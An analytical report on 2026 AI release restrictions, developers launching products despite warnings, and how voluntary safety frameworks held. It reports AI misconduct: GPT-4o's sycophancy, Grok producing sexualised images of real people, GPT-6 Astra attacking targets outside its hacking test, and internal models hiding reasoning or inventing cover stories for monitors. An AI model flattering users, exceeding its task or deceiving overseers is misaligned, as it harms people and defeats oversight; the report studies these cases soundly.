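### OpenAI's turn

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved companies. Two White House offices had asked for the restriction. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to limit a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

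OpenAI had not judged GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release. In the company's tests, the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, found flaws in two browsers but could not build a complete attack without help, so it fell short of the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework. The company had been showing the model to officials for a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but it didn't expect to need their approval for each customer (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* to making such a process the "long-term default", arguing that it keeps good tools from defenders as well as everyone else.

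OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after further tests by CAISI and 13 days after the limited release. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release models (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official cited a 2 June executive order that rules out mandatory licensing of AI models.

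OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models within hours. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Critics also told Roytburg and Nolan that officials could use such a system to favour some companies, and that a company treated unfairly would have nowhere to appeal. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon for months when the order came. There is no proof that the dispute influenced the decision, but without published criteria the public has to trust the government's motives too.

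### How long the restraint lasted

The table separates the periods in which Anthropic limited access on its own judgement from those in which the government was responsible.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who had access | Who limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April–9 June | 63 | Selected organisations (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic |
| 9–12 June | 3 | The public (Fable 5), selected organisations (Mythos 5) | Anthropic, through safeguards |
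| 12 June–1 July | 19 | No customers at first, then some US organisations (Mythos 5) | The government, by order |
| 26 June–9 July | 13 | About 20 companies at first (GPT-5.6) | OpenAI, at the government's request |

Anthropic's voluntary restraint lasted nine weeks if it ended with Fable 5, compared with the nine months for which OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2, a far weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* stressed how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding all existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

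The restraint also arguably continued in a weaker form. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and Fable 5 is supposed to pass hacking requests to a less capable model. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's stronger hacking tools, so the company still controls who may use them. But since the release of Fable 5, an attacker outside the programme has needed only a subscription and a way past the filters, whereas in April they couldn't reach the model at all.

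### How soon rivals caught up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was already on general sale when the AI Security Institute published its results for the model at the end of April. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview did about equally well on the Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, succeeding 71.4% and 68.6% of the time (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete the simulated attack on a company network (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was generally available, unlike Mythos Preview.

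Anthropic's lead lasted longer by other measures. The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed a second simulated attack that the first version had failed. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was the strongest model on two new tests of writing exploits. OpenAI did not claim to be competitive on one of them, ExploitBench, until GPT-5.6 Sol, which became available to the public three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Rivals therefore needed about three weeks to match the model on a broad range of hacking tasks and perhaps three months on building exploits. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

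Skilled attackers may not have needed to wait for access to Mythos Preview. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Schneier (2026) points to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that performed just as well when its user gave it more help. If that is right, withholding Mythos Preview mainly kept it from people who couldn't provide that help, who are probably the largest group of potential attackers but not the most dangerous.

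### Whether defenders used the time

The best argument that withholding the model worked is that software companies fixed real flaws before attackers could use a similar model to find them. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) called Anthropic's handling of the model a "public-spirited process". Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software.

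Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed in total.

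It gave fuller figures for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. The model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in over 1,000 projects. Anthropic and six independent security firms checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 62.4% as both real and serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, and they had fixed 75. So six and a half weeks after the announcement, maintainers had fixed about one in seven of the serious flaws reported to them and perhaps 2% of the estimated 3,900.

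Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. It also thought it had missed some fixes that nobody announced. It admitted that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and users then have to install the new version. Nine weeks was long enough for well-staffed companies such as Mozilla to make good use of the model, but too short for much of the software that everyone else relies on.

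Defenders were racing to finish this work before others used rival models to find the same flaws, and one such model was already on sale in April. The release of Fable 5 was not necessarily the deadline, because its filters were meant to keep its hacking skills out of reach. Anthropic could help defenders by giving them early access, whatever its rivals did.

Weaker public models helped defenders too. In the first three weeks after the launch of a security product built on Claude Opus 4.7, customers used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explained that these companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Open-source maintainers, however, already knew about more flaws than they could fix, so giving their projects more money and staff might have achieved more than a longer delay.

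### The commercial explanation

Restricting the model also made business sense. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the price of Anthropic's Opus models. About 200 firms had access by June, Wingrove and Metz reported, and Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion, had filed confidentially to go public. The restriction could also be criticized, as GPT-2's had been, on the grounds that warning of danger is good publicity.

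Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power for a general release in April, in which case it lost less by withholding the model. Its spokesperson denied that computing was a constraint, but the denial was about adding a few dozen organisations. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had enough capacity.

But a government laboratory, which had no shares to sell, confirmed that the model was a real advance in hacking, so Anthropic did not invent the danger for publicity. Anthropic also gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model while OpenAI sold a close competitor. It then released Fable 5 with filters that annoyed paying customers, and it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, a policy that it said had real drawbacks.

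Commercial pressure better explains why Anthropic stopped withholding the model than why it withheld it in the first place. In April the company had strong evidence of danger and no adequate safeguards. By June it had better safeguards, but it also had a rival in the market and was preparing a share sale, and it changed its public assessment within a week. The improved safeguards may have been reason enough to release the model, but the company would have faced the same temptation if they had been slightly worse.

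### Who could check the company's judgement

Outsiders could check the model's abilities much more easily than whether Anthropic was right to withhold or release it. The AI Security Institute published its results, and the research groups METR and Epoch AI tested the model before the announcement. But so few people had access that the broader security community had not verified wider claims about thousands of flaws (eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity*).

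Anthropic had a good reason for this secrecy, as publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. For many flaws, it instead published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can compute the code again to confirm that the text hasn't changed. This can prove that Anthropic had described the flaw by April, but the code alone doesn't show whether the flaw is serious.

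The model's system card gives some reason to want outside checks. In it, Anthropic admitted that late in testing it found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. It also relied increasingly on subjective judgement, because the model had reached the top scores on many of its tests.

At first, there was no independent check on Anthropic's decisions. The company chose to withhold the model, selected the partners and decided when the safeguards were ready. It had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable 5, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company. Amazon, a large company whose calls senior officials answered, was the first outsider to challenge the decision effectively. In Verasight's June poll, taken during the shutdown, most people said they didn't know enough about the dispute to choose a side.

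When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report possible bypasses. It also began drafting a scale for rating their severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A bypass would score higher if it gave attackers abilities they couldn't get from existing tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little skill to use or was easy to find. Developers and officials could then at least use the same scale when they disagree about how severe a bypass is, although the companies drafting it also sell AI models.

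## When have developers gone ahead despite warnings?

Developers have launched several well-known products after their own staff or testers raised concerns, and most of those concerns proved at least partly right. The quality of the evidence varies, because OpenAI published its own account of one such decision, while much of what outsiders know about Google and xAI comes from employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI released models with serious known faults, but there is no public evidence that any developer refused a request from testers or officials to delay a model during those months.

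### The 2023 request for a pause

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers didn't stop quickly. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, including Elon Musk and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Decoder counted three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the signatories.

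No major developer agreed to pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. That was close to what the signatories wanted, but Altman described it as OpenAI's existing plan. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and said when it released Gemini in December that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. This was the kind of training the signatories had asked developers to pause. Anthropic and Meta released models in July that were weaker than GPT-4, which the letter allowed.

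Musk registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared and announced it in July. A new company benefits when the leading ones stop, so his signature is poor evidence that he would hold back a model himself.

The letter was also very general and named no fault in any model that a developer could have fixed. No one has traced a disaster during the six months to a model stronger than GPT-4. This doesn't prove the signatories wrong, since many of them were worried about later systems and the lack of rules for them.

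### Bing and Bard

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that June, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had warned Microsoft against rushing the launch before the model had more training. A user in India, where Microsoft was testing the chatbot, had also complained on the company's public support forum in November 2022 that it was insulting. After the launch, the chatbot threatened some users and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft said long conversations confused the model, and on 17 February it limited each conversation to five questions.

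Google staff who tested Bard before its release found dangerous answers. Bloomberg reported in April 2023, citing internal documents and current and former employees, that one tester thought Bard's instructions for landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another thought its scuba diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. Members of the team that reviewed AI risks wrote that Bard wasn't ready, but their director, Jen Gennai, overruled them. Gennai said she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch.

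Google opened Bard to the public in March and labelled it an experiment. Bard did make things up, as testers had said, but nobody seems to have publicly linked an injury to its advice. Most users probably didn't ask it about dangerous tasks such as landing a plane.

### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety staff had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks. Unnamed employees said that they had felt pressure to meet the launch date and that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams.

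In results published in August, OpenAI rated the model's risk as low in three areas and medium in a fourth, persuasion. Its rules allowed it to release a model with those ratings. The hurried tests may well have been accurate about the risks they covered, but they didn't cover how months of conversation with the model might affect a distressed teenager. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and their complaint cites the compressed testing.

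### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear, because OpenAI described its own decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's responses on several measures, such as correctness and safety. For this update, the company added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

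Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, mostly in its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in the launch process.

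OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impression, and later called this "the wrong call". The problem was clear by the Sunday after the launch. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and it later restored the old version.

Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* concludes that the company released the update prematurely. It also includes other explanations from staff, such as model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed a system message, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI emphasized training instead, but both may have contributed, since OpenAI's first remedy was to change those instructions.

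OpenAI's account is unusually candid, but the company wrote it after millions of people had seen the fault, and outsiders can't check how strongly the testers expressed their concerns. OpenAI doesn't mention a rival or a deadline. If its account is complete, the company went ahead mainly because it trusted measurements that couldn't detect the problem.

### Grok and the sexualised images

xAI's chatbot, Grok, is built into X, the social network that Musk also controls. X's safety teams repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly illegally, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article. Two people also said that xAI's own safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025, while similar teams at rivals had dozens. A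 person who worked on the image generator estimated that it had complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone since that spring.

These claims come from unnamed sources, and neither company responded to the newspaper's detailed questions. But the problem was also public by June 2025, when a post on X about Grok's responses to such requests received more than 27 million views. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X's legally required reports on risks in the European Union never mentioned Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

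In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could alter a photograph of a real person. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, about 190 a minute, and that 23,000 of them appeared to depict children. Vergnolle calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the estimate, because not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition.

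The company first responded on 4 January, when X's safety account threatened to remove illegal content and suspend the users who made it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out*. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers but left the separate Grok app unchanged, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported that lawmakers and victims called the restriction insulting and ineffective.

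On 14 January the company announced that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). For the Grok app, it promised a block only where such images are illegal, and The Washington Post found that Americans could still make them in the app. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) connects the change to a global backlash. The company first limited the feature 11 days after the surge began and announced the broader block after 16 days.

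The restrictions also worked poorly. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. With so few requests, the difference has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so Grok may not have improved at all. Months later, sexualised images of famous women were still on the service. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused the same kind of prompts, while Google's Gemini gave mixed results, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

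Musk said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that he knew of no naked images of minors, and that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes have unexpected results. But the reporters didn't need to hack anything. In 17 of their first 45 successful requests, they had told Grok that the image would be used to degrade the person.

During the scandal, Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same days of the previous month, although some of the new users may have come for other reasons. The European Commission opened an investigation in January and had not announced a decision by early December.

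### OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face attack

A developer can also ignore a warning about a model it hasn't released. Months before OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time (Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report). The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, but the claim that nobody added any security measures afterwards comes from the employees.

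OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for such concerns, but needs to improve faster (Yang, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, on the Chinese news site DoNews).

Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI would probably have noticed it sooner.

### Known faults in the models of late 2026

The British AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that the model, when asked only to complete a hacking test, sometimes attacked targets outside the test. Astra invented fake identities and submitted malicious code to simulated open-source projects. These were supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's programs depend on. Astra ran them in 29.2%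 of the simulations (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*), more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

OpenAI's own test with tempting targets had suggested the opposite, because Astra never attacked them. The two tests used different situations, so both results can be correct, but a company that had only its own result would have judged the model too favorably.

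The Institute published its findings on 28 September, 25 days after the release, and didn't say that it had objected to the release. For its tests, it had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them. OpenAI therefore released Astra with a serious fault and extra safeguards, but there is no evidence that it overruled the testers.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, is a similar case. OpenAI disclosed that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that both GPT-6.2 models had at first become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that reached the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework. OpenAI added monitoring, but Mowshowitz doubted it would be enough when it mattered most.

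Staff raised broader objections that month, though reporters again didn't name them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several feared executives would put profit first.

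The companies hadn't released those models, so the fear was about a future decision. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. Six days later, Anthropic announced its six-week delay.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares decisions about particular products and tests. A dash means that, as far as outsiders know, the developer didn't reverse or limit the release because of the warning.

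| Decision | Warning | Evidence of the warning | Time until the developer changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, 2023 | The model needed more training | Unnamed sources, a public complaint | 10 days |
| Bard, 2023 | Dangerous and false answers | Internal documents, employees | — |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Too little time for tests | Unnamed employees | — |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | The model felt slightly off | OpenAI's own account | 2 days |
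| Grok image editing, 2025 | Illegal sexual images | Unnamed employees, public complaints | 11 days to the first limit |
| OpenAI's internal tests, 2026 | Too little monitoring | Emails that reporters saw | Months, after an attack |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Attacks outside the task | Published government tests | — |

Speed mattered in most of these cases. Microsoft and Google were responding to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and its executives cited release dates when they rejected the request for monitoring. xAI was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and Musk pressed staff to increase the number of seconds people spent talking to Grok.

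Vague warnings were easy to dismiss. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had only an impression that something was wrong, while the model's test scores were good. After that sycophancy episode, the company promised to block launches over problems such as deception, even when the evidence was only qualitative. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it scored poorly on alignment tests. The cancellation fits that promise, but it doesn't show that a tester's hunch would now be enough to stop a launch. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but thought a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

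With Grok, X's safety teams predicted a specific harm that might break the law, and users had been complaining about it for six months before xAI made the tools available to everyone on X. Vague warnings therefore can't explain the decision. The harm also affected people who might never have used Grok, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger had altered, whereas a ChatGPT user who disliked being flattered could stop using the product.

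### The case for going ahead

Developers who proceed despite a warning can point out that warnings are often wrong. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, notes that odd models are common during development and that it is very hard to work out what is wrong with them. Testers might feel uneasy about ten updates when only one has a serious fault. The public record also makes warnings look more accurate than they are, because employees rarely tell the press about dangers that never appeared. The fears about GPT-2 are one of the few well-known false alarms.

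But a warning with a one in ten chance of being right still justifies a delay if the delay would do less than a tenth of the harm it would prevent if the warning is right. Postponing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o for two weeks would have done OpenAI very little harm, because customers already had a good version of the model. The company could have used the time to build a test for flattery. The case for delay is even stronger for Grok, since hardly anyone would have suffered from waiting longer for a tool that edits strangers' photographs.

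Delaying a release can sometimes harm the public too. OpenAI objected that the limits on GPT-5.6 left critical infrastructure more vulnerable (NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026)). That is a good argument for releasing a model that finds security flaws, and it might justify releasing GPT-6 Astra with its filters, but it doesn't justify releasing a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about scuba diving.

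The most persuasive defence of going ahead is that release reveals faults that testing misses. Millions of users found Bing's problem with long conversations within days and GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend. Both companies hosted their models and could correct them quickly, so finding the faults this way did the public fairly little harm.

Even in these cases, the developer already had some warning. Microsoft had received the complaint from India, and OpenAI had heard from uneasy testers. OpenAI had also tried a small release first, but the results were misleading because users rate a flattering model highly at first. Wide use of Grok exposed no problems that the safety teams hadn't predicted, and the company was still slow to act.

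Developers can also learn from releasing a model only if users can see its faults. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them. A customer who receives finished work from such a model would be even less likely than the developer to notice a problem.

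## How well have developers' written safety promises held?

The leading AI developers have kept many of the written promises that required little of them, such as describing what their models can do, but their promises to stop have held less well. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Auditors have checked dozens of smaller promises, but they mostly measure what a company publishes, and a company can publish a lot without ever holding back a model.

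### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024 (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and to share what they learned with governments and one another. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated pictures and sound, and publish reports on what their models can do. Finally, they promised to research risks to society and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

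A company could keep all eight White House commitments and still release every model on schedule. The White House said companies should make sure their products are safe before release, but the commitments under that heading cover only testing and sharing information. The first version also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

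The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went much further. Sixteen signed at first (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*), and later signatories brought the total to 20. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to decide in advance what it would do if a model reached them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that, in extreme cases, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

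This is a real promise of restraint, covering training as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are adequate, so a developer can make the promise easy to keep by setting the threshold high.

There was already some reason to doubt the companies' promises when they signed. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers had agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three of the four still hadn't given the Institute pre-release access in late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

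### How a safety framework works

The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish safety frameworks that turned their promise into a procedure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026.

OpenAI wants to prevent harm on a scale that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three kinds of AI ability that might lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, hacking, and self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger.

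OpenAI tests its models during development and before release. If a model seems to be underperforming on purpose, one option is to assume its true ability is at the top of the plausible range.

The result determines which safeguards OpenAI needs. The company may not release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Until the company has specified what those safeguards must achieve, it has to "halt further development".

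A group of OpenAI managers, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decision.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also says it "may adjust" its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

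### The framework applied to an invented test

Suppose OpenAI wants to know whether a new model reaches its High threshold in biology. A model does so if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers recruit 60 science graduates. Half use the model without its filters, and half use only 2021 tools. Biologists judge that 18 of the 30 people with the model produced a workable plan for making a known pathogen, compared with 6 of the 30 without it.

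The model has raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, far more than chance would explain. But the definition sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful", and having a workable plan is still far from having a weapon. The Safety Advisory Group could defend a decision either to treat the model as High or not to. We assume here that the group is cautious and treats it as High.

OpenAI must now protect the model's weights to its High security standard and have safeguards against misuse ready before release. If it builds a filter and testers still get a dangerous answer in 2% of their attempts, someone has to decide whether that is low enough. The online critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the company mostly didn't specify how sure it must be that safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

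If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends delaying a model by a month to improve its filter, OpenAI's leaders may agree, or they may overrule the group and release the model immediately. If they agree and a competitor then releases an equally capable model with no filter, they may decide that a better filter is no longer worth the wait. One of the four conditions for doing so is that they acknowledge it publicly, which outsiders could check. OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the other three.

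The same test result could therefore lead to a month's delay, an immediate release or a release with weaker safeguards than planned, and OpenAI could call any of these consistent with its framework. But the framework still requires OpenAI to run the tests, and to have some safeguards in place before it releases a model it treats as High.

### The first model that might have been Critical

OpenAI's rule on Critical models had its first serious test in August 2026. After several days of evaluations, the company concluded on 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It isolated Astra's test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring the model's reasoning during training. It also paused the internal work on Astra that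 didn't yet meet these stricter requirements.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had the right safeguards. The framework actually requires OpenAI to halt, but only until it has specified a Critical standard for safeguards and security. OpenAI had not specified one in its April 2025 framework. If it wrote one during those days in August, it could continue any work that met the new standard without breaking the rule.

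Astra had been rated Critical by the time OpenAI released it, 27 days after the announcement. The promise clearly had some effect, because the company acted before it was certain and told the public within a day. But OpenAI wrote the standard for continuing while its most capable model was waiting for release, and no outsider had to approve it.

### What the auditors measured

Wang and colleagues carried out the most systematic audit of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside experts. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Its score is its points divided by 30.

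The companies averaged 53.3%, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13.3%), although it had signed a year later than most. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the next eight.

The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or about three quarters. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. It is hard to say, for instance, what a company must do to keep a promise to "advance privacy". Differences of a few points between companies therefore don't mean much.

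Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters for restraint because a thief can release a model that its developer has withheld. The study gives the average score on this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the individual results support the lower figure. Three companies met two of the three indicators, eleven met none, and the other two can only have met one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or 16.7%.

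A company may score low only because it doesn't disclose its security measures, which it can have good reasons not to do. High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, but many of them make no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also credited companies for useful steps even when other conduct contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

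All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the US government. None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company has ever delayed a model, so OpenAI's score of 83.3% is not evidence about whether it would delay one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring restraint. Its seven reviewers used 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI (2.28 points) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. The grades for safety frameworks alone were similar, with a B- for Anthropic, a C+ for OpenAI and a C for Google DeepMind, but DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

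Ten of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators cover information sharing and only four cover safety frameworks, so disclosure still counts for a lot. But the reviewers also looked at who could stop a release. They recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and they found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. They found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

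The same reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and complained of a "moving goalpost". Anthropic still came first in the index because the grades also cover testing, research and openness, where it did comparatively well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

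### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had not published one (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They had not done so even though publishing a framework takes only some staff time and outsiders can easily check whether a company has done it.

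No full audit of the Seoul promises seems to have appeared in 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers covered some of the signatories. Two of them were more than a year late in publishing the frameworks they had promised. Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed as Zhipu.ai, still had not published one in June, and the reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one.

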